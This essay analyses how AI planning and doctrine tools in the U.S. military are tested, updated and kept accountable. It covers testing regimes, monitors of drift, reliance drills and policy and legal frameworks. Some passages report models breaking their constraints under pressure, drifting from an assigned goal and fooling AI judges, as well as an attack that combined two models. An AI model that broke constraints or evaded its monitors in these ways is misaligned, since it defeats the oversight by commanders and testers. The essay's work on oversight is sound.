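Commanders often cannot say exactly what they want until they face a particular choice. Suppose a commander would accept losing one vehicle to cross a river an hour sooner, but would not accept losing six to cross six hours sooner. If a planning tool counts each hour saved as 1 point and each lost vehicle as minus w points, the first judgment requires w to be less than 1 and the second requires it to be more than 1, so no single weight can express both. A developer can add a limit of three vehicles, but only after someone has thought of this case, and there will be others.

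Devitt raises the difficulty herself. She quotes Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who denied that any model of war could support a commander at all times. She also cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter to patients, because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can have narrow functions, so it may be possible to plan acceptable behavior for a torpedo that has to disable one ship, or for robots searching a mine for survivors.

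That reply works less well for a tool that helps plan a whole battle. Hepworth and colleagues have a better one, which is to leave the purpose in ordinary language and state precisely only the limits and when to ask. Intent statements between people leave gaps too. The objection does show that weights in software should not become the only record of what a commander wants. If the written statement remains the authority and the weights are a translation of it, someone can find and correct translation errors.

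### Intent that goes out of date

Even a perfect translation can stop being useful. Devitt also quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Software could make such a plan more dangerous by applying it quickly and consistently.

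Advance control directives deal with change most clearly, because each operation gets a new one. The driverless vehicle's reporting limits also help, but only with changes that somebody anticipated. A limit on travel time, for example, would not reveal that the field hospital had moved.

An officer who re-signs the same statement every month will probably stop reading it. Devitt warns that decisions with ethical consequences can become a box-ticking ritual. Renewal after particular events seems more promising, because the person signing would always have something new to consider. A doctrine office could require a new signature when a commander leaves, a developer replaces the model, or reports show that the enemy has changed how it fights. It could also require one after every fifth revision, together with a comparison between the latest text and the original.

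### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers soon reported that human error was mainly to blame. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged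 pipe that started the accident. Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. The pilots took much of the blame for a failure that also involved the design of the automation.

Requiring a named person in a doctrine office to approve every version could put that person in the same position. Suppose a brigade without a reserve loses a river crossing, and investigators find the approving officer's signature on version 10. She had two days to review the draft and no copy of version 1, and she could not have delayed publication without her superior's consent. The captain who planned the crossing is even easier to blame, because the manual did include an instruction to consider a reserve. Blaming either of them would leave the reports, the summarizing tool and the previous nine approvals unchanged. If a person made the final decision on the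 Minab strike, that person may also have had no practical way to learn that the site was a school.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome before it happens, not just someone to blame afterward. They add that holding people responsible without the relevant control may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The officer approving version 10 therefore needs the original text and the reasons behind it, enough time to compare them with the draft, and the authority to refuse. Without these, investigators can identify her from her signature, but she will not be able to tell them why brigades stopped keeping a reserve.

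## How updates are tested and approved

An officer needs time to compare a new version with earlier ones, but U.S. policy now pushes for faster updates. In an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and called for an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026).

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Developers are to gather feedback "within days not years" and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also wants the services to build AI into how they develop tactics, techniques and procedures. Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an AI integration lead, who is responsible for developing AI tools alongside new ways of fighting.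 If models and procedures change at the same time, it will be harder to tell which one changed a unit's behavior.

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can "waive non-statutory requirements". Hegseth's list of obstacles includes testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. The board could therefore waive a safeguard that only department policy requires.

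Hegseth also told the department to treat slowness as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment. He may have meant agreement among offices, but AI researchers use the word for whether a system does what people intend. If he meant it in that sense, he was accepting that some tools will depart from their users' intent. That is much harder to accept in a tool that ranks assaults than in one that corrects grammar.

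There is a good case for approving updates quickly. In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, a single faulty algorithm caused most of one company's invalid recommendations. If a fix took six months to approve, planners would spend that time using a tool that was wrong three times in ten. Newer models also kept to their assigned goal in the investment-fund experiment, where an older one drifted. Rivals are also moving ahead. The Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

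The case is weaker for any particular update, because a model that is better on average may be worse at the job in question. Richard and colleagues cite tests in which many models broke their constraints under pressure, and newer generations were not reliably safer. The 30-day period also starts when a company releases a product, whether or not anything has changed on the battlefield. Hegseth wants officials to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission. Use is easier to count, but it can rise because staff have stopped checking the system's output.

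### What has happened since January

The best public evidence on the pace of testing and approval comes from GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was due early the next month, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, almost nine months after the launch. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it arrived. An official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, that the department was "moving at wartime speed".

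These were new suppliers joining the platform, so the delay does not show how long an update to an approved supplier's model takes. There appears to be no public figure for that. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that all three services he examined routinely need three to six months or longer to authorize software on their networks. The Army also needs a separate assessment before a tool cleared for office networks can go to the field. Courtney suggests that authorizing GenAI.mil as a whole, instead of each model on it, could shorten the process. He describes the Barrier Removal Board as dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. There seems to be no public list of its waivers.

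*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models and versions. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security, and offices must keep monitoring how AI tools perform in operation. The instruction would apply to a planning tool, but it is about software, so doctrine writers who draft a manual with AI probably don't have to record the model.

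Few people are available to oversee all this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). By then, officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*). GAO also asked ten offices about one AI system each, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). That survey ended in August 2025, before the strategy and the new instruction, and ten cases are too few to describe the whole department.

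The Pentagon's operational test office lost nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office oversees tests of weapon systems, so the effect on planning software is uncertain. Still, a gap between practice and intent is most likely to grow when a department makes more updates with fewer reviewers.

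### Why a pass on the old version does not carry over

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 published testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO, to identify what each assumes about the system under test. They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. Suppose a planning tool does well on 20 river crossings in March. The claim is that its rankings are sound, and the 20 results are the evidence. The argument is that the tool a brigade uses in June will behave like the one developers tested in March. If the developer replaces the model in April, that argument no longer holds, even though the results are still on file.

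A small change in the model can have large effects because an AI agent works in a chain of steps. A new model that words its first search differently may find different reports, and therefore propose a different route that requires different units. Testing the new model alone before putting it back into the tool is not enough. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models, each of which gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time when attacked separately. An attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. The attack was deliberate, so the percentage does not apply to a planning tool, but the experiment shows that parts that pass tests separately can still fail when used together.

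### Comparing the new version with the old

To recognize a change, testers must first know how much the old version varies on its own. Richard and colleagues recommend running the old version many times on the same task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. Testers can then replace the model and repeat the runs. With a planning tool, they should also hold the document store and the scoring weights fixed. If the developer wants to change the weights in the same release, that change needs a second test.

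Testing each version several times matters because results can differ more between runs of the same version than between versions. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents reported effects too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

Testers can also record everything a tool received during a run, such as search results and replies from other software, and play it back to the new version. This removes one source of variation, but the recording will have no reply if the new model requests a report that the old one never opened. Testers therefore also need a complete copy of the document store as it stood on a particular date.

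Choosing the scenarios is harder. Developers of self-driving cars declare the weather, roads and speeds a car should handle, then draw test scenarios from those conditions. Richard and colleagues think military testers could declare similar limits for a tool, but they concede that war is harder to specify in advance and that an enemy will try to exploit whatever the tests left out.

Sampling test cases by type can miss dangerous errors. For example, an AI system might propose two moves, one sending a maintenance unit to another support area and the other removing the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are unit reassignments, so a tester who groups cases by type might check the first and treat the second as covered. Grouping scenarios by the consequences of an error would be safer. The test set should also include cases that the old version failed, and the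 same crisis with and without a deadline, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in Payne's games with deadlines.

A change in behavior may appear in a system's steps before it appears in its answers. A new version might recommend the same crossing as the old one without opening the engineers' report, and so be right by luck. Testers should therefore compare which sources each version consulted, which tools it used and in what order. AI can help sort thousands of these records, but it is an unreliable judge of them. Richard and colleagues cite studies in which an AI judge's verdict changed when researchers reworded the marking instructions without altering their meaning. In another study, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

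After the update, a frozen copy of the approved version can keep running beside the new one and receive a sample of the same live inputs. If their outputs begin to differ more often, someone should find out why. A monitor that keeps adjusting its baseline for normal behavior might miss a slow change, because each week's small shift becomes part of the next week's baseline.

These methods come from civilian software and early research papers. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that many remain unvalidated for command and control.

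### How much testing each update needs

Testing every update in full would make the 30-day target impossible to meet for some tools. Courtney proposes three tiers of review. Low-risk software, such as chatbots and document summarizers, would go through automated checks within 72 hours. Tools that support a mission, such as aids to intelligence analysis, would get a 15-day review when one service adopts a model that another has certified. Targeting software and other safety-critical AI would need a full case that it can be trusted, with no fixed deadline.

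Testing tiers are a sensible idea, but a tool's tier should depend on how people use its output rather than on the type of tool. Sorted by type, a document summarizer belongs in the 72-hour tier. But if a doctrine writer uses it to find out what 30 reports have in common, anything it misses could be left out of a manual that every brigade follows. The same summarizer might need three days of testing for office correspondence and several weeks for doctrine.

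Agreeing in advance on which changes need no new approval can also save time. U.S. regulators allow this for medical devices, and Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the practice. A division might let a developer fix display errors and speed up searches without new approval, but require it for any change to the model, the scoring or the sources. The developer would still have to show that a supposed display fix did not alter the rankings.

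### Safeguards beyond testing the software

Tests can show that a tool has changed, but not whether staff would notice a bad plan. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this by planting errors in AI output and recording who catches them. They compare these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own employees. In their demonstration, they instructed GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing wrong answer to a heart-condition question that it usually answered correctly.

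The organizers first decide what kind of error would matter and how to stop the drill before it does harm. Afterward they check that nobody acted on the false advice, explain the exercise to the participants and offer training to those who missed the error. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make people anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. They also rule out live drills in settings such as nuclear command, where organizers should use a separate training system.

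Drills suit doctrine offices fairly well because a draft takes months to reach the force, which leaves plenty of time to remove a planted error. Organizers can also plant omissions, such as a summary that leaves out every report of a failure, which the West Point experiment could not test. A drill needs many planted errors, though. Reviewers who miss one error in ten would still catch all of 10 planted errors about 35% of the time, but they would catch all of 30 only about 4% of the time.

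A dissent run, in which staff tell the AI to argue against the plan they prefer, is meant to counter anchoring. If the War College team that trusted Donovan's plan had asked for the most likely reasons the plan would fail, the limits on resources might have come up sooner. But a language model can produce objections to any plan, including a good one. An objection is useful if it names something staff can check, such as the weight a bridge can carry. Staff should also write down their own doubts before the run, because the AI's list may anchor them too.

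Comparing models from several companies could reveal an error peculiar to one of them. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same one or two models can all fail for the same reason, and they suggest that armed forces buy from more than one supplier. Doctrine writers could now compare the three companies' models on GenAI.mil and check the points where they disagree. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because three models given the same 30 reports will all miss whatever those reports leave out.

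Keeping a record of sources for each passage lets people later trace where a sentence came from. A useful record would list the reports behind the passage, the model version and the person who accepted the wording. It should also list the reports that the tool read but did not use, so that a reviewer can check them for omissions. Software has to save this information when it creates the text, but Richard and colleagues note that developers rarely build it to do so.

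Plans and approvals can also remain in force after the facts behind them have changed. When a commander approves a river crossing, the staff could write down what would invalidate the plan, such as the water rising by a meter or a second enemy battalion reaching the bridges. Doing this beforehand matters because people committed to a plan may explain away a warning, as NASA's reviewers did with the damaged O-rings. Software can monitor measurable conditions, but a person has to judge whether the plan still serves its purpose.

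An expiry date on an approval covers changes that nobody listed as reasons to retest. Richard and colleagues recommend that remaining uncertainty have a named owner and that test evidence expire under defined conditions. The file on the Minab school was at least six years out of date, and an expiry date might have made someone look at the site again. But an overworked office could renew every approval without checking. A tool also should not stop working during a battle because its approval has lapsed, so the approval should specify which older version or manual method takes over.

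| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Record of models and versions | Nobody can tell which model produced a result | Required for software made with AI; no known equivalent for manuals |
| Monitoring after deployment | A tool changes in service unnoticed | Required, but practice is uncertain |
| Repeated runs and replay | Normal variation hides a change | Tested on civilian AI agents; proposed for command and control |
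| Frozen copy of the approved version | Slow change looks normal | Proposed |
| Reliance drills | Staff stop checking | Proposed; companies use similar email tests |
| Dissent runs | Staff anchor on the first plan | Proposed |
| Comparison of several models | One model's error goes unchallenged | Proposed for doctrine and planning |
| Sources for each passage | Nobody can trace or check the wording | Citations in use in some lessons-learned tools; fuller records proposed |
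| Invalidating conditions | A plan outlasts its assumptions | Proposed for AI planning tools |
| Expiry dates | An approval continues by default | Proposed for AI in command and control |

### A worked example: the ranking changes

Suppose a supplier releases a new model, and a developer wants to install it in a division's planning tool. The division commander has named a colonel, Ruiz, to decide whether to accept it. Her team keeps 20 river-crossing scenarios for this purpose, along with a dated copy of the documents, the scoring weights and the commander's reference statement. (All the details and numbers here are invented.)

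The team runs each scenario 30 times on each version, for a total of 1,200 runs. At five minutes a run, with ten running at once, this takes ten hours. That fits within the 30-day target, so finding people to study the results is harder than completing the runs.

The new version's rankings stay within the old version's normal variation in 14 scenarios but fall outside it in the other six. In one of those six, the old version ranked a night crossing upstream first in 24 of 30 runs. The new version ranks it first in only seven, and ranks an assault across two bridges first in the rest. A difference this large would almost never occur by chance.

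A test with one run of each version could easily have missed the difference between them. If one of these two plans always comes first, both versions would choose the same plan about 34% of the time (0.8 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.77). Such a test would also give false alarms, because two runs of the unchanged old version would disagree 32% of the time.

The team then checks the new version's logs for the reason and finds that it usually opens an engineers' report that the old version skipped. According to the report, the bridging equipment for the upstream site will arrive six hours late. When the team removes the report and repeats the runs, the night crossing returns to first place. This explains four of the six changes, and in those four the new version is better because it responds to a delay that the commander would want to know about.

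In the other two, more worrying scenarios, the order mentions that supply trucks will need the bridges after the assault, and the new version still recommends shelling the enemy positions on them. When the team deletes the sentence about the trucks, the ranking stays the same. The old version ranked the assault lower whenever the sentence was there, so the new version has stopped responding to one of the commander's reasons.

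Ruiz also needs to know whether her planners would catch this error. The new version's plan already contains it, so the team does not need to plant one. The team gives the plan to eight of her planners on a training network, and three approve it. A model from another company points out the damage to the bridges in both scenarios, while the new model's dissent run mentions it in only one.

Ruiz restricts the new version because the failures have a recognizable cause. Staff may use it only when the force will not need the bridges afterward, and must otherwise use the old version. Her approval expires after 60 days, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the commander changes the intent. She could have accepted the update without this restriction if the engineers' report had explained all six changes. If the failures had been scattered across unrelated scenarios, she would have had to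 roll it back, since nobody could have told in advance which plans to distrust.

She signs a two-page record that names both versions, describes the six changed rankings and gives her reasons. It also includes an objection from the division's logistics officer, who wanted a rollback because tired planners might sort an order wrongly. The commander receives a summary because the update affects which plans rank highest.

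Three weeks later, the new version and the frozen copy of the old one start to give different results more often than the team expected from the tests. The team finds that a planner had used the new version for an order that mentioned the supply trucks only in an annex. The logistics officer was right, and Ruiz rolls back the update.

The team has to do more than reinstall the old model. Richard and colleagues describe how outdated information can survive in an agent's memory and in the summaries it has passed to other agents. The team therefore has to list every plan the new version produced, correct the summaries that drew on those plans and warn the brigades still using them. Ruiz also needs the old model to be available. Suppliers retire old models, so the division should have secured continued access before it began the update.

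## Who is accountable under law and policy

The commander of Colonel Ruiz's division chose to make one officer responsible for the planning tool, but could have named nobody. Most detailed rules on military AI concern weapons, so they apply to manuals and planning tools only indirectly, if at all. How much a rule helps keep a named person accountable for each version depends on whether it covers doctrine and decision support, whether an update leads to a new review, and who answers for the result.

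### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must ensure that both kinds of weapon let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

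Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The U.S. government defended the vagueness in a 2018 white paper, calling "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Under this standard, nobody has to steer the weapon by hand, because people can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. A standard this flexible is hard to fail, although it is close to the philosophers' view that someone can be in control without being present at the last moment.

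The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or other systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that summarizes 30 reports for a doctrine writer. It also does not cover a planning tool that ranks river crossings, even though people will die whichever plan the commander picks.

The directive uses doctrine as a safeguard. The services must write doctrine and TTPs for their autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and review them periodically, so that commanders understand what each weapon can and cannot do. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before they enter service, and must verify that the doctrine, design and training together allow appropriate human judgment. The Pentagon is relying on good doctrine, but the directive sets no requirements for how writers produce it, with or without AI.

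TTPs sometimes help determine a weapon's category. Under the directive, certain homing missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous when they rely on TTPs "to maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. Suppose the TTPs for such a missile tell crews to fire within two minutes of the last sighting. A truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel about 1.3 kilometers in that time. An AI tool, asked to make the language plainer, then changes the instruction to "fire soon after the last sighting", and some crews begin waiting ten minutes. By then the truck could be almost 7 kilometers away, and a bus could be where it was. The missile is now more likely to hit something no operator chose, even though neither it nor its software has changed.

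A change to the weapon itself would get more scrutiny. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change must go through suitable tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. In a more demanding senior review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. An autonomous weapon they have already approved needs another such review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved.

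A modified weapon is compared with the approved weapon, not its latest version, so ten small changes can in principle together require a new review. Doctrine offices could use a similar rule. But the directive does not define "substantially", and the service that owns the weapon must submit it for review.

A change in doctrine is not on the list. The homing missile is semi-autonomous, so it would not have needed a senior review in the first place. The service, through its periodic reviews, and the combatant commander would be responsible for catching the reworded sentence. The combatant commander, the officer in charge of operations in a region or field, must make sure that nobody uses the missile as an autonomous weapon without approval.

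The directive assigns duties to particular offices and requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates a weapon to act with appropriate care and within the law of war, but it sets no penalties. The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, a law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration.

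### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. No updated text appears to be public, so outsiders can still examine only the January 2023 version.

The memorandum applies to all AI in the national security agencies, including tools for planning and for writing doctrine. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This comes closer than anything in Directive 3000.09 to requiring approval for each new version of a planning tool, but the memorandum does not name the approving official, specify the tests or define a material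 change. The clause also covers only changes made by a company or an adversary. It would not apply if a division's own staff replaced the documents the tool reads or raised its penalty for lost units.

Commanders and agency heads are to remain accountable "at every level of command", but only for the obligations listed just before that sentence, which concern free speech, ideological bias, privacy and unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses even those obligations as "lip service". Accountability for a poor plan or a manual that has drifted would have to come from another source.

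The revision of Directive 3000.09 could widen its scope. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the directive cover the software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. They note that the existing definition depends on the operator's role, not the system's components. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike would therefore already meet it if no operator intervened. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, likewise favors updating the definitions over replacing them.

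Even this wider definition would exclude most planning tools, because an officer approves the plan before anyone fires. Bondar and Mande go further in one sentence, which would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, that covers software that allocates artillery shells among brigades, and arguably a tool that summarizes reports for a manual on river crossings. Three senior officials could not review all of these, so a wider directive would need lighter review for software that influences an attack less directly.

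### Precautions and command responsibility

International humanitarian law applies whatever software a headquarters uses. Its main rules on precautions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 57, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

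The duties in Article 57 bind a staff officer who uses a planning tool for an attack, but they do not obviously bind someone who wrote the manual two years earlier and planned no attack. Article 57 requires no review when a developer updates the tool, but the duties arise again with every attack, so an officer cannot rely on an older version's good record. New software can also change which precautions are feasible. If a program can compare old and recent images of a building in a few minutes, a commander will find it harder to argue that there was no time to check it.

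Under command responsibility, superiors can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Additional Protocol I applies this rule to superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who did not take the feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. The statute of the International Criminal Court is broader for military commanders and includes those who should have known.

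Command responsibility was made for massacres and mistreated prisoners, and it deals poorly with software errors. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and a planning tool is not legally a subordinate. Staff who honestly mistake a school for a barracks may not have committed a war crime, since war crimes generally require some form of intent or recklessness. If they committed no crime, their superior cannot be liable under this rule.

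Testing records could change that. Suppose a division's test team reports three times that a targeting tool repeatedly selects schools, and the commander keeps using it without extra checks. The reports would be strong evidence of what the commander knew. A record like the one Ruiz signed protects an officer who took sensible precautions and makes it harder for a superior to claim ignorance.

Even when no individual is guilty of a crime, the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces can also discipline or dismiss people for negligence. This is the most realistic form of individual accountability when a manual has drifted over successive revisions, but it requires evidence of who approved which changes.

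### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of the same Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine before using it whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, so the duty covers more than hardware.

In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that lawyers should consider how forces will use a weapon under their doctrine, tactics and operating procedures, and should review a weapon again if someone modifies it after it has passed. On that view, lawyers should review the new TTPs for the homing missile, as well as any software update that changes what the missile attacks. Directive 3000.09 partly matches this view, since it requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous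 weapon.

Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software that recommends targets is a means of warfare, and the argument for counting software that helps to write a manual is even weaker. Each state also conducts its own legal reviews and need not publish them. Relatively few states are known to have a regular review procedure.

An Article 36 review would probably not help with the weakened instruction about reserves, because it assesses whether a way of fighting is lawful. Telling brigades to "consider" keeping a reserve may lose a battle, but no rule of international law forbids fighting without one, so a lawyer could properly approve all ten versions of the manual. Most drift of this kind would stay well within the law.

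### Britain, NATO and China

Policies written for military AI tend to cover more than weapons. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. NATO adopted an AI strategy with six principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised it in 2024. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. China published a position paper on military AI in 2021, after proposing a definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons in 2018.

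| Policy | Doctrine and decision support | Updates | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | Covers AI across defence, so it reaches a doctrine writer's tools but not the manual as such | Assurance throughout a system's life | Senior officers named for responsible AI in defence organizations |
| NATO principles | Cover any AI application that members develop or consider deploying | Testing across the whole life cycle | People with clear responsibility, whom each member designates |
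| Political Declaration | Includes decision-support systems by name | Testing across the life cycle, with monitoring of systems that keep learning or updating | A responsible human chain of command |
| Chinese position papers | General principles for military AI, with more detail on weapons | Objects to weapons that learn beyond human expectations | People, who bear final responsibility |

JSP 936 has the most practical force of the four because British defence staff must follow it and it assigns duties to particular officers. But it regulates the AI system rather than the manual. If a writer uses an approved tool correctly and the resulting paragraph leaves out 26 reports, the manual may be flawed even though the tool meets the rules.

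The NATO principles leave each member to work out its own procedures, and the Political Declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse the Declaration agree to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning or updating. This clause is unusually relevant here, but it does not cover whether a planning tool still responds to a commander's reasons.

China's 2018 definition of an unacceptable weapon is narrow. It lists five features: the weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and evolves in ways people did not expect. If a weapon must have all five, a fully autonomous drone with an off switch would be acceptable. The fifth feature fairly describes drift inside a weapon. But China's papers for international meetings reveal little about how its armed forces approve a manual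 or test a planning tool. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

Contracts with AI companies also contain rules. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. This language lets the government use a model for anything the law permits and bars the supplier from adding its own restrictions.

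Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract from July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. The company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Negotiations failed, and early in 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels but invoked a rarely used statute, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

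The government's case is partly that elected leaders and the chain of command should make decisions about military operations, because they answer to the public for them and a company does not. A supplier with its own restrictions could, at least in theory, refuse a lawful task mid-campaign. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that Pentagon officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing tasks they considered authorized and necessary.

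Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell its product for two uses it considers dangerous, and that the government punished it for saying so. U.S. District Judge Rita Lin in California agreed on the second point. On August 27 she ruled that the designation violated the company's constitutional rights, and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be unusual if it suspected the company of sabotage.

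However, the government had used two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to challenge them in separate courts. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation that Lin had not considered. Huamani reports that this decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work. For the Pentagon's users, this is the ruling that matters in practice, despite Anthropic's win under the other statute. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

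NSPM-11 makes the government's view general policy and orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Neither position does much to keep doctrine under human control. Anthropic's two exclusions would not have stopped anyone from drafting a manual with Claude or using it to propose courses of action, and Claude was running inside Maven during the war with Iran. An "any lawful use" clause settles what officers may do with a model, but not whether a new version is fit for the job. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier could quietly change a model's behavior is reasonable, and it applies to every supplier, including one that accepts the clause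 and has good intentions.

Removing Claude is a large update too, because any office that built a planning tool on it has to move to another model. Contracts could require suppliers to announce every change to a model and keep the previous version available for a set period, so an officer like Ruiz can roll back an update.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which may soon become a new source of Pentagon doctrine. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to an acquisition system that is not keeping pace with technology. Each service will also create a component command for it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

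For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo from the two officials setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. They wrote that the command should reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, and that the Pentagon would nominate its commander by January 7. Its approved mission, which does not mention doctrine, is to lead the department in autonomous warfare, building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply and working to "operationalize adaptation".

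Under Directive 3000.09, the services write doctrine and tactics, techniques, and procedures for their own autonomous weapons, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops the joint doctrine. Combatant commanders are supposed to follow these when they use the weapons. If the new command were an ordinary combatant command, it would therefore be expected to follow drone doctrine written by others.

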